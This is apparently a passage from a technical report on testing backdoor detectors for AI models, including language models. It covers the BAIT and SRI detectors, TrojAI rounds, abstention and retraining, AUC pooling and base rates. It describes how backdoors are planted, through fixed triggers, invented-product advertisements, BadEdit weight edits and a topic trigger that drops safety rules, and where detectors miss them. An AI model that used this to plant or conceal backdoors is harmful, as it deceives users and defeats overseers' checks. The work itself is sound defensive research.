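Its backdoors were also easy to find, because each trigger and each planted response was a fixed phrase that the models had memorised. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only "mercury", the model would produce the other two words, which an ordinary model rarely does, so a detector could find the trigger by having the model generate text.

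For October, the evaluators kept fixed triggers but made the responses vary. In one example, the model answered the user's question correctly and then moved on to advertise an invented product related to the question. The model composed advertisements that were not in its training data, so a detector could no longer look for one memorised sentence.

### Why weight analysis struggles with size

The training sets in these rounds are too small for most detectors that learn from weights. Suppose six of the 12 April training models are backdoored. A feature unrelated to backdoors has a 2 in 924 chance, or about 0.2%, of separating the two groups perfectly, so a detector that examines 1,000 such features will find about two that do. Larger models make the problem worse because they have more layers and so yield more features.

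Reese and colleagues also give spare capacity as a reason why backdoors leave a fainter trace in large models. A network that needs nearly all its weights for its normal task has little room for a backdoor, so adding one tends to cause visible disturbance, whereas an oversized network can absorb it. In tests with the same dataset and type of trigger, weight-based detection was less accurate on larger models, although they caution that the models also differed in other ways.

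Memory limits rule out some methods. SRI built a detector that learns from raw weights instead of summary statistics, but analysing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on SRI's graphics card. A single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix in the Llama 2 model used in April contains more weights than those ten layers combined.

Detection was easier for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who reported perfect accuracy for adapters on three families of language model. An adapter contains only the changes made in fine-tuning, so their detector did not have to find those changes among billions of other weights. They also had 500 labelled adapters for each base model. A buyer who receives a complete model with an unknown history has neither advantage.

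### Searching for the planted response

Trigger inversion had a better record on text. In four TrojAI rounds between April 2021 and January 2022, detectors from a group at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts achieved AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94, each measured on at least 360 test models. Those from a group at Indiana University achieved AUCs of 0.75 to 0.84 in the same rounds. The models tested were much smaller than today's, and each did one job, such as judging reviews.

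For the April 2024 round, the Purdue group built BAIT, which looks for the planted response and ignores the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. When a model has learned a fixed response, each token in it strongly predicts the next, even if the trigger is absent. BAIT uses this as follows:

1. It takes a set of ordinary prompts and adds the same token to each, as if the model had begun its reply with it.
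2. It averages the model's predictions for the next token over all the prompts and keeps the few likeliest candidates.
3. It extends the reply with each candidate and repeats the process, dropping sequences on which the model is too uncertain.
4. It scores the completed sequences by how likely the model found them.
5. It does this for every token in the vocabulary, and flags the model if the best score is above 0.9.

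One of the test backdoors made the model reply with a line praising someone called Michael. In a clean model, the words after "Michael" depend on the prompt, so no continuation has a high average probability. The backdoored model should continue with the same words of praise whatever the prompt.

SRI's detector for the same round looks for memorised text more directly. It generates sequences from the model, splits each into a beginning and an end, and measures how much the beginning raises the probability of the end. If the end has a probability of 90% after the beginning and one in a million without it, the pair is suspicious.

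Both detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on the April models. But the test included only about six backdoored models, and a detector that catches 80% of backdoors would catch all six about a quarter of the time, so detectors with perfect scores here could still miss a fair number of backdoors. The AUCs of 0.92 from the earlier rounds are lower but much better measured. Reese and colleagues give no trigger-inversion result for the October models, whose responses vary.

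### What BAIT's other tests support

BAIT's developers also tested it on 110 models they had fine-tuned themselves, half of them backdoored:

| Base model | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 15 | 15 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 15 | 15 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 15 | 15 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 10 | 10 |

These backdoors needed two triggers at once, one in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and one in the user's message. The planted responses were fixed sequences of 5 to 20 words. The developers varied the random seed, the number of epochs and the share of poisoned data. They also backdoored three of OpenAI's closed models through the company's fine-tuning service, to check that BAIT works without access to the weights.

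Over the whole collection, including the 12 April models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98. Five older search methods that the developers adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

One procedure with one threshold covered all four bases, which is better evidence of generality than a separate detector fitted to each. BAIT also passed a test on models that its developers could not have tuned it to. They built it during the first of two versions of NIST's April round, and on the second it had an AUC of 1.00 at the first attempt, with no adjustment.

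The false positive rate is harder to judge because the account by Reese and colleagues gives the average AUC but not the share of clean models that score above 0.9. The clean models were also trained on general instruction datasets. A more demanding test would include harmless models with a stock phrase, such as a medical assistant that ends every answer with the same disclaimer. BAIT might flag such a model because it has also learned a fixed response.

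The threshold may also produce more false alarms on some base models than on others. BAIT keeps the best score over all possible first tokens, of which Llama 2 has 32,000 and Gemma about 256,000. A larger vocabulary gives a clean model more chances to exceed 0.9 by accident. The ten clean Gemma models are too few to rule out a higher false-alarm rate.

These tests support the claim that BAIT finds backdoors with a fixed response in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters fine-tuned from four known base models. The claim doesn't cover larger models or responses that vary, but it is useful and stronger than most in this field. BAIT also needs no knowledge of the trigger, whereas Lelle's adapter detector had the real trigger among its test phrases.

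Attackers already have other options. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes the model drop its safety rules when a topic such as computer science comes up. The backdoor has no fixed trigger or response. This helps explain why they call large language models an unsolved security problem even though two of their programme's detectors had perfect scores.

### More base models or more variants

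An evaluator who can make 48 fine-tuned language models, half of them backdoored, has to decide how many base models to use. Fine-tuning all 48 from one base gives a good estimate of a detector's performance on that base. Using several bases makes the estimate for each one less precise but gives a better idea of how the detector will perform on a new base.

The trade-off depends on how much the detection rate varies between bases. Suppose a detector finds 80% of backdoors on average, and its true rate differs between bases with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With *B* bases and *N* backdoored models in total, the variance of the measured average is

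*s*²/*B* + (*p*(1 − *p*) − *s*²)/*N*

where *p* = 0.80 and *s* = 0.15. More variants shrink only the second term. With 24 backdoored models, the standard error of the estimate is:

| Base models | Backdoored models per base | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 17 points |
| 3 | 8 | 12 points |
| 6 | 4 | 10 points |
| 12 | 2 | 9 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra bases. With the single-base design, testers would also underestimate the error. They would calculate about eight points from the 24 verdicts, because those verdicts don't show how much other bases differ.

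Four backdoored models per base are enough to expose a complete failure but too few to identify a partial one. A detector with a true detection rate of 80% on a base will miss all four less than 0.2% of the time, but it will miss two or more about 18% of the time by chance.

Testing many variants of one base model is better when the claim is about that base. A company that hosts adapters for one popular model cares little about other models. With 24 backdoored models, it could test every combination of four attacks and three training recipes, with two models for each. The results would show which attacks evade the detector and whether the recipe matters. The same number of models spread over six bases, with four variants each, could not show this.

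Smaller models from the same family are unreliable stand-ins for larger ones, as the failure of Lelle's weight statistic on the larger Qwen model showed. An evaluator can save money by using small models to discard detectors that fail even on those, but still needs to test the remaining detectors on some models of the size the claim covers.

Other ways to reduce the work are safer. Some attacks need very little training, so an evaluator can easily add one as a second recipe to a test that otherwise relies on fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing weights directly and needs only 15 example texts and their poisoned versions. If the detector needs no training, the evaluator can also download fine-tuned models from reputable developers instead of making clean ones, and count how many the detector flags. These models have stock phrases and odd habits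 that laboratory models lack, but nobody can be certain that they are all clean, so their results belong in a separate row.

An evaluator who wants to make a general claim about language models could sensibly spend about two thirds of the budget on about six unrelated base models, with a few clean and backdoored versions of each. The rest can go to more versions of the base models on which the detector did worst, to find out whether the weakness is real and which attacks cause it. The overall average should exclude these extra versions, because the evaluator chose their base models knowing that the detector did poorly on them.

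## Testing abstention, recalibration and retraining

An unfamiliar architecture or training recipe can make a detector much less accurate, but a buyer can adjust the detector. Malware researchers came to expect their classifiers to become less accurate over time, so they also began to measure how well a system could limit that decline. A classifier can abstain on uncertain files, and its operators can label new files and retrain it. The same options exist for backdoor detectors, though few researchers seem to have tested them.

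### How a classifier withholds a verdict

A classifier with a reject option can abstain when it is likely to be wrong and leave the case to a human expert, as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains. Transcend, a system from 2017, applies this to malware by comparing each new file with known ones. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, work out the theory behind it and introduce a faster version, Transcendent:

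1. The developers set aside some known apps as calibration samples. They also choose a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse an app fits a class. Drebin separates malware from harmless apps with a boundary, so the score can simply rise as an app gets closer to that boundary.
2. The classifier labels a new app. Its p-value is the share of calibration samples from that class whose nonconformity score is at least as high as the new app's.
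3. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, the system withholds the verdict.

Suppose ten harmless calibration apps lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.8 from the boundary, and the system withholds a "harmless" verdict if its p-value is below 0.15. A new app falls on the harmless side at a distance of 0.6. Two of the ten calibration apps are at least as close to the boundary, so the p-value is 0.2 and the system keeps the verdict. For an app at a distance of 0.3, only one calibration app is at least as close, so the p-value is 0.1 and the system withholds the verdict.

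An app at a distance of 3.0 from the boundary has a p-value of 1, even if it resembles nothing in the training data. This score measures closeness to the boundary, so it can't catch an unfamiliar app that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence. Distance from the centre of the class would be a better score for that purpose.

### What abstention achieved on Android malware

Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on the next 48 months. They chose thresholds that gave the best F1 on the kept apps while withholding fewer than 15% in calibration. These are the F1 scores averaged over time (AUT):

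| Basis for withholding | No abstention | Kept apps | Withheld apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-values, one calibration set | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| p-values, majority vote over ten sets | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Drebin's own probabilities, one set | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Drebin's own probabilities, ten sets | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The classifier's confidence was a poor basis for deciding when to abstain. With one calibration set, Drebin would have done slightly better on the apps it abstained on than on those it classified.

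The F1 score of zero in the first row means that Drebin would have missed all the withheld malware. Drebin may still have been right about many of the withheld harmless apps, because F1 does not include harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes. Barbero and colleagues go too far in taking the zero to mean that Drebin would have misclassified every withheld app.

The system withheld about 26 apps a day on average, and the rate rose as the classifier aged. When Barbero and colleagues required all ten sets to agree, the system eventually withheld every app.

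The gain also varied between studies. *TESSERACT* applied the method to Drebin, using one calibration set and a nearly identical collection of apps, and the AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. That experiment withheld fewer apps, about 20 a day. Barbero and colleagues warn that results with a single calibration set depend on how lucky the split is.

The original Transcend experiments simulated drift by joining two separate malware datasets. Barbero and colleagues found that the training and test malware in those experiments differed far more than in their own date-ordered data, which made drifting apps easier to spot. An evaluator of backdoor detectors could make the same mistake by developing a detector on ResNets and testing abstention only on transformers. The test should also include less obvious changes, such as a new training recipe.

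### The price of new labels

Retraining requires someone to label new samples. Active learning reduces this work by choosing which samples to label. In the most common version, uncertainty sampling, analysts label the apps the classifier is least certain about, and the developers add them to the training set.

*TESSERACT* compares the options over 48 months and 201,490 test apps:

| Strategy | Apps labelled | Apps withheld (Drebin / DeepDrebin) | AUT, Drebin | AUT, DeepDrebin |
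|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Active learning, 1% a month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Active learning, 5% | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Active learning, 10% | 20,127 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Monthly retraining on everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Abstention | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, or about 42 a month, brought nearly half the benefit of labelling all of them. Full retraining would take about 138 labels a day, while Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80.

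The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because its scores cover only the apps the system kept. Somebody still has to deal with the roughly 30,000 it withheld. The number withheld depends on how the classifier is trained. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training set from about 10% to 55%, the system withheld only 10,891 apps, and the AUT on the rest rose slightly, to 0.56.

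### Retraining when an alarm sounds

A drift alarm can further reduce the amount of retraining by triggering it only when the data change. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested this on classifiers that distinguish two families of Android malware. They sorted one family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing. Their best alarm learns where most samples in a batch lie and goes off when the proportion of outliers in a later batch changes. This alarm works without labels, but retraining still requires them.

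A neural network trained only on the first batch averaged 82.5% accuracy. Retraining on every batch raised this to 96.7%. Retraining only after an alarm gave 94.9%, with about 65% fewer retraining runs.

These figures are optimistic because Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test samples, and they describe the results as an upper bound. They also did not compare the alarm with retraining on every third batch, which would have saved about as much, so the benefit could come from retraining fairly often rather than from the alarm's timing.

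Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, have published a test plan but no results yet. They will compare alarm-triggered retraining with no retraining, retraining every four weeks, and retraining after a measured fall in performance. They fix all the thresholds before testing. They also separate the decision to withhold a verdict on one file from the decision to declare that the whole classifier needs attention.

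### Adapting to new malware families

FARM (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) sorts Windows malware into families and combines abstention with two kinds of adaptation. The system, trained on eight families, reduces each file to 32 numbers, chosen so that members of a family lie close together. It flags a file as drifted if the file lies too far from every known cluster.

On 4,000 newer samples of the same eight families, FARM flagged 32%. It was right about 94% of the files it accepted, compared with 81% if it had classified all 4,000. It would also have been right about 54% of the flagged files, so abstaining on them also discarded many correct answers.

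FARM did worse than its average on one family, simda. It accepted 245 of the 500 simda samples and misclassified 104 of those, or 42%. Guldemir and colleagues list this error rate as 21% because they divide by all 500 samples, including those FARM declined to classify.

Guldemir and colleagues then tested FARM on eight families that were absent from training. It flagged at least 83% of the samples in each of seven families, but only 20% in the eighth, vobfus. Vobfus often installs malware from two families that were in the training set, and FARM placed its samples close to theirs. When the researchers removed both families from training, vobfus formed its own cluster, so including them had made vobfus harder to recognise as new.

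FARM adapts once at least ten flagged samples form a cluster, using their average position to represent the new family. This method gave an average F1 of 0.85 on the eight new families. Full retraining, after at least 100 samples of a family had accumulated, raised the average to 0.94. Most of the improvement came from the vobfus family, which rose from 0.61 to 0.99, and the virut family did not improve.

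The test apparently included the samples used for adaptation. This matters little with ten samples out of 500, but 100 would be a fifth of the family. A separate experiment kept the adaptation and test samples apart. With ten labelled examples from each of the eight new families, FARM assigned 77% of other samples to the right family. The figure was 65% with one example per family and 78% with 20, so doubling the labels from ten to 20 added little.

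FARM sorts only malware, so it can safely treat a new cluster as a new malware family. A new cluster of AI models would usually contain both clean and backdoored ones, and a backdoor detector would still have to tell them apart.

### Three results for a new architecture

When a new architecture arrives, an evaluator can test a backdoor detector in three conditions. The detector can stay exactly as it is, its operator can reset the threshold using clean models of the new architecture, or the developer can retrain it on new clean and backdoored models. Suppose the three tests give these results on the same sealed models:

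| Condition | New models needed to adapt | AUC | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 0.80 | 96% | 70% |
| Threshold reset | Clean | 0.80 | 32% | 5% |
| Retrained | Clean and backdoored | 0.93 | 67% | 5% |

The first row shows the detector a buyer would have on the day the architecture appears. It finds nearly every backdoor but also flags most clean models, so its verdicts are almost useless.

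Resetting the threshold (recalibration) corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't change how the detector ranks models. It cannot make a detector useful if the ranking is almost random, as MNTD's was on unfamiliar traffic-sign architectures. With a threshold that flags 5% of clean models, such a detector would typically flag only about 5% of the backdoored ones.

The number of clean models limits how precisely the operator can set the threshold. If the operator has 19 and flags any model that scores above all of them, the false positive rate will average 1/20, or 5%. But there is about a 14% chance that the true rate for a given set is above 10%. With 99 clean models and a threshold at the fifth-highest score, the average is still 5%, but that chance falls below 3%. The operator also has to be sure that the models are clean, which may be difficult for an architecture that only strangers have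 used so far.

Retraining takes much more computing time. At Yang and colleagues' pace, training 512 new image classifiers would take 128 hours on one graphics card. The developer also has to choose which attacks to plant. If the new training models all have sticker triggers, a good score on other sticker triggers shows that the detector has adapted to the architecture, but is little evidence that it can detect other attacks on that architecture.

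The evaluator should report the three results separately because they measure different things. The retrained detector is effectively a new detector built by the same method. Its AUC of 0.93 would mislead a buyer who has only the old detector, while the old detector's 0.80 would understate what a company able to retrain could achieve. Reporting all three also shows which investment would help. Here, clean models alone are enough to fix the false alarms, but finding most of the backdoors requires retraining.

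Retraining can also make a detector worse on familiar models. Barbero and colleagues mention that neural networks that learn continuously from new malware can lose accuracy on older samples. A retrained backdoor detector should therefore be tested again on the old architectures.

For a rule that needs no training, such as MM-BD, only the first two conditions apply unless the developers redesign the rule.

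### Separate models for adapting and testing

Models used to adapt a detector can't also be used to test it. In the example with 19 clean models, the threshold is their highest score, so testing on the same 19 would give a false positive rate of zero however badly the detector worked. After retraining, a detector may have memorized the labels of its new training models.

The evaluator can avoid this as follows:

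1. Divide the new architecture's models into an adaptation pool and a sealed test set, keeping related models on the same side.
2. Test the unchanged detector on the sealed models.
3. Reset the threshold with clean models from the adaptation pool, and apply it to the scores from step 2.
4. Retrain the detector on part of the adaptation pool and set its new threshold on clean models from the rest. Then test it on the same sealed models.
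5. Repeat step 4 with different amounts of data, such as 20, 100 and 500 models.

All the conditions use the same sealed set, so any difference between them comes from the adaptation and not from easier or harder test models. The developers should see no scores until the end, because they could otherwise use the first result to guide the retraining. The last step shows how quickly the detector improves, much as the active-learning table does for malware.

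Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI required its official containers to support retraining on similar models, which lets evaluators run this kind of test on other people's detectors. An evaluator can build a new population of models, run the submitted detector on it, retrain the detector and compare the two versions, without asking the team to rewrite its code. The evaluator can also use the container to measure how performance depends on the number of training models.

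The requirement covered only "similar" models, so it did not guarantee that a container built for image classifiers could retrain on language models. TrojAI also had a development track that used the same test models but waived the software requirements, so a detector could score well there without being easy to retrain. Even when a detector can be retrained, a test is still needed to show whether it works on a new architecture.

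### Coverage and accuracy

Tests of backdoor detectors with abstention seem to be rare. MNTD, ArcGen, MM-BD and BAIT give a score or verdict for every model they can process, and their developers evaluated them that way. In TrojAI, a team that was unsure about a model could answer "50%", but that counted as a score rather than an abstention. The case for testing abstention therefore rests mainly on malware research.

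An evaluator who does test it needs to report coverage, the share of models on which the detector gives a verdict. Suppose a test has 60 models with known architectures and 40 with a new one, half of each backdoored, and the detector abstains on all 40 of the new ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 27 | 3 | 20 |
| Clean | 2 | 28 | 20 |

The detector is right in 55 of its 60 verdicts, or 92%. But it gives verdicts on only 60% of the models, covering all of those with known architectures and none with the new one, so it doesn't help a buyer whose model has the new architecture.

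The detection rate also depends on which models are counted. The detector flags 90% of the backdoored models on which it gives a verdict, but only 54% of all the backdoored models. If the buyer uses the models that get no verdict, 23 of the 50 backdoored models get through. If the buyer rejects them, 22 of the 50 clean models go unused. Sending these models to an expert avoids both problems only if the expert can find backdoors that the detector can't.

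The evaluator should record the verdict the detector would have given on each model it abstained on, to check whether it abstained on the right ones. If those verdicts would have been just as accurate as the ones it gave, abstaining reduced its coverage without improving its accuracy. Models that a detector cannot process, such as those with the wrong number of classes for MNTD, should also count as abstentions. Otherwise, a detector that runs on very few models could seem more accurate than one that attempts them all.

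Small populations make abstention harder to set up. If a developer has only six clean models for calibration, the p-value can take only seven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. With a threshold of 0.15, the detector would abstain only when a model fits worse than all six, which would happen by chance to about one in seven ordinary clean models.

### Unfamiliar does not mean backdoored

A drift alarm shows that a model differs from those the detector was built on. In the Android tests by Barbero and colleagues, the share of harmless apps withheld stayed fairly stable, while the share of malware withheld varied with how poorly the classifier performed, so most of the drift that hurt the classifier was in the malware. A new model architecture changes clean models as well as backdoored ones, so the alarm would sound for both, and treating it as a sign of a backdoor would mean rejecting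 every model of a new design.

A test can hide this if its clean and backdoored models have different architectures. The evaluator can check by using the unfamiliarity score as a backdoor detector within each architecture separately. An AUC near 0.5 means the score barely separates backdoored models from clean ones in that architecture, although it may still help in deciding when to abstain.

Mistaking a new threat for a familiar one is more dangerous. The Vobfus malware family was new to FARM but resembled families it knew, so FARM assigned most Vobfus samples to the wrong families without raising an alarm. A new attack on a well-known architecture could likewise go undetected if it barely changes the features that the detector measures. The test should therefore include models with familiar architectures and new attacks, and count how many of them the detector passes as clean without abstaining.

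## Computing and reporting the results

A finished test produces one row per model, listing the model's family, whether it has a backdoor, and the detector's score. Different ways of combining these rows can produce very different headline figures.

### The mean, the worst family and the pooled score

The evaluator should start with a separate score for each family, and put the lowest next to the mean. These are three summaries of ArcGen's AUCs for patch triggers, each covering the same six architectures:

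| Images | Mean of six AUCs | Lowest AUC | "All" column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Small colour photographs | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

ArcGen does about equally well on traffic signs and colour photographs when judged by the mean. It does worse on traffic signs when judged by the lowest AUC, and worse on photographs when judged by the last column.

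The last column comes from Yang and colleagues' table of results for each architecture. It can't be a plain average of the AUCs, because for MNTD on traffic signs the column gives 0.75 and the average is 0.72. For photographs, the six AUCs are 0.92, 0.92, 0.94, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.75, which average 0.88.

Pooling would explain both differences. A pooled AUC compares every backdoored model with every clean one, regardless of architecture. If six architectures are equally represented, only one pair in six contains two models of the same architecture. If the 0.80 is a pooled score, ArcGen ranked pairs from different architectures correctly only about 78% of the time.

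Mixed pairs can distort the pooled AUC because scores from different architectures may not be on the same scale. Suppose a detector gives two clean ResNets 0.1 and 0.2 and two backdoored ones 0.4 and 0.5. It gives two clean EfficientNets 0.6 and 0.7 and two backdoored ones 0.8 and 0.9. The AUC is 1 for each architecture. But pooling the models gives 16 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, and the clean model scores higher in the four that compare a backdoored ResNet with a clean EfficientNet, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. No single threshold separates clean from backdoored models in both architectures. A threshold of 0.3 flags every EfficientNet, and one of 0.75 passes every ResNet.

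Pooling can also raise a score. Suppose a detector ranks one architecture's models perfectly and gives every model of another architecture the same score, between those of the first architecture's clean and backdoored models. The two AUCs are 1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75. The pooled AUC is higher, at 0.875, because the detector correctly ranks every pair of clean and backdoored models from different architectures.

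Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found the same effect in text classification. The AUCs in four rounds of cross-validation were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%. When they merged the scores from all four rounds into one list, the AUC fell to 80%, because each round used a separately trained classifier and the four classifiers' scores were not on a common scale. Forman and Scholz recommend averaging the separate AUCs unless the study is meant to penalise poor calibration.

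Both figures are useful for backdoor detectors because they apply to different users. The AUC for a single architecture is relevant to someone who knows the model's architecture and has a threshold for it. Someone with only black-box access may not know the architecture and has to use one threshold for all models, so the pooled AUC is closer to the performance they would get. *On Averaging ROC Curves* (2023) mentions a related tool, the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which accounts for characteristics that influence a classifier's scores. Architecture would be one such characteristic.

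F1 needs to be calculated differently. In another example from Forman and Scholz, one classifier had an F1 of 58%, 69% or 73%, depending on how they combined the results of the same four rounds. The 58% came from adding up all the true positives, false positives and false negatives before calculating F1, and simulations showed that this method had almost no bias.

Some software also leaves a family out of the average if the detector flags nothing in it, because precision there is zero divided by zero. In a test of new architectures, the omitted family could well be the one where the detector does worst. In a third example, averaging F1 over the rounds gave 67% when a round with no flagged items counted as zero and 89% when the software skipped that round.

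### Fixing the threshold before the test

AUC leaves open whether a threshold chosen on known families works on new ones. The evaluator can measure that directly:

1. Decide what false positive rate the users can accept.
2. Set aside some development families that play no part in training.
3. Run the finished detector on them, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within the limit in every one of these families.
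4. Freeze the threshold and run the detector on the test families.
5. Report the true and false positive rates for each test family at that threshold.

The second step matters because a detector usually separates backdoored from clean models better in the families it was trained on than in new ones. Similarly, *TESSERACT* tunes a malware classifier on data later than the training data, seeking the highest recall that keeps the false positive rate under a chosen maximum.

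Unlike AUC, the resulting pairs of rates show what has gone wrong. Suppose the limit on false positives is 5%. On one new architecture the detector flags 95% of backdoored models and 40% of clean ones, and on another it flags 20% and 1%. The threshold is too low for the first architecture and too high for the second, though the detector might rank the models within each architecture quite well. If it flags 30% of backdoored models and 25% of clean ones on a third, moving the threshold probably won't help much.

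### Why TrojAI switched to AUC

The TrojAI leaderboard originally ranked detectors by their average cross-entropy over all the models. For each model, the cross-entropy is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer.

Suppose a detector is right about 90 of 100 models and always states a confidence of 99.9%. Its log loss on each of the ten mistakes is −ln 0.001, or 6.9, so its average over all 100 models is 0.69. Answering "50%" every time would also score 0.69. A second detector that is right about only 80 models but always states a confidence of 80% scores 0.50, which is better because lower log loss is better.

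The first team can fix this without improving the detector. If it limits every probability to between 0.1 and 0.9, all 100 verdicts stay the same, but the average falls to 0.33, which would have met TrojAI's early target of 0.3465.

Reese and colleagues report that teams quickly learned to do this. They also found that cross-entropy could rank an accurate detector below a less accurate one whose mistakes were smaller, and that it encouraged answers close to 50%. AUC removes the incentive to adjust probabilities in this way. In the example above, AUC is 0.90 both before and after the change if the mistakes are split evenly between clean and backdoored models.

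AUC also gives equal weight to all parts of the ranking, including parts that no user would care about. Consider two invented detectors:

- Detector A gives 60% of backdoored models a higher score than any clean model, and ranks the other 40% at random among the clean ones.
- Detector B gives 60% of clean models a lower score than any backdoored model, and ranks the other 40% at random among the backdoored ones.

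Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.80. With a threshold that flags 1% of clean models, A finds about 60% of the backdoors and B finds 2.5%. A company that screens thousands of models needs a detector like A. B would suit a buyer who wants to be sure about one model and is willing to reject many clean ones. The true and false positive rates at a frozen threshold show the difference between the two detectors. The evaluator can also report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% if the test has enough clean models to measure it.

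### How many flagged models have a backdoor

About half the models in most backdoor tests have a backdoor. In use the share is surely much lower, and this changes what an alarm means. If *T* is the true positive rate, *F* is the false positive rate and *π* is the prevalence (the share of models that have a backdoor), then

share of flagged models with a backdoor = *πT* / (*πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

For a detector that finds 90% of backdoors and flags 5% of clean models, the results are:

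| Prevalence | Flagged models with a backdoor | Passed models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.011% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.001% |

At a prevalence of one in a thousand, 100,000 models include 100 with a backdoor. The detector flags 90 of them, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models.

People tend to overlook this when they hear that a test is accurate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* works out the consequences for software that searches activity logs for break-ins. In its example, a small computer network produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from break-ins. If the software flags all 20 and also flags one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of the flagged records come from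 break-ins. If it still flags all 20 but flags one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% do.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such software much more than missed attacks do. The same is true of the backdoor detector above at a prevalence of one in a thousand. Finding every backdoor instead of 90% of them would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 15%.

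Axelsson also argued that people stop responding to alarms when too many are false, drawing on studies of power stations and factories. This applies to a company that investigates every flagged model, but less to a buyer choosing between several similar models, who can reject a flagged model without knowing whether the alarm is real. For that buyer, a false alarm only means having to choose another model.

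Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for language models with published weights. Even a low false positive rate is a burden for the operator of a large repository. Any scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every million models it checked.

A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Reese and colleagues suggest combining less accurate defences that need few resources with more accurate ones that need more. When one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a flag from a second detector with the same error rates raises the chance that the flagged model has one from 1.8% to about 24%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a natural trojan in a clean model could make both detectors flag it.

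Stated probabilities need the same correction. A detector calibrated on an even mix of clean and backdoored models might report a 95% chance of a backdoor. If only one model in a thousand has a backdoor, the same evidence implies a chance of about 1.9%.

### Estimating the real prevalence

Nobody seems to have measured how many public models have a backdoor in their weights. The available figures concern other threats. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a scan of 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face that found "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. The Next Web (2026) reported that the same site, which hosts more than a million models, had hundreds of malicious ones that could run any code the attacker chose on the computer that loaded them.

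Neither number is a good estimate of how common weight backdoors are. The first is about 4% of the repositories, but it includes findings that were only suspicious, and some of those may be false alarms. The second counts attacks through program code, and someone who can run code on a victim's computer has little need for a hidden trigger. A scanner that checks files for dangerous code would also miss a backdoor that consists only of unusual weights. The true prevalence could therefore be lower or higher than either figure.

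Malware researchers have far better data than backdoor researchers, but their estimates of how common malware is still differ. *TESSERACT* lists several estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious: about 6% from one company's records, 8% from a measurement study, 6% to 10% from Google and 16.3% from the AndroZoo archive. It advises others to make their own estimates and update them regularly.

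A single assumed prevalence would be much harder to defend for backdoored models. The evaluator can report results for a range of prevalences, such as one in 10 to one in 10,000, and let users choose the one that fits their situation. A higher prevalence is appropriate for a model that a stranger uploaded under a name similar to a popular model's than for one downloaded from its original developer.

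It also helps to report the prevalence at which half of all alarms would be real, which is *F* / (*T* + *F*). For the detector above, this prevalence is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. A user who thinks backdoors are rarer than that should expect most alarms to be false.

### What no false alarms can prove

A detector that flags none of the clean models in a test may still flag many in use. If its true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms on *n* clean models is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

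*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is a one-sided 95% limit, and for large *n* it is close to 3/*n*.

| Clean models, with no false alarms | The true false positive rate could be up to |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 68 | 4.3% |
| 240 | 1.2% |
| 3,300 | 0.09% |

TrojAI's two language-model rounds had 12 and 136 test models. If half the models in each round were clean, a detector that flagged none of the clean ones could still have a true false positive rate as high as 39% in the first round and about 4% in the second. The same limit applies to missed backdoors, so a detector that finds all six backdoors in a test may have a true detection rate as low as 61%.

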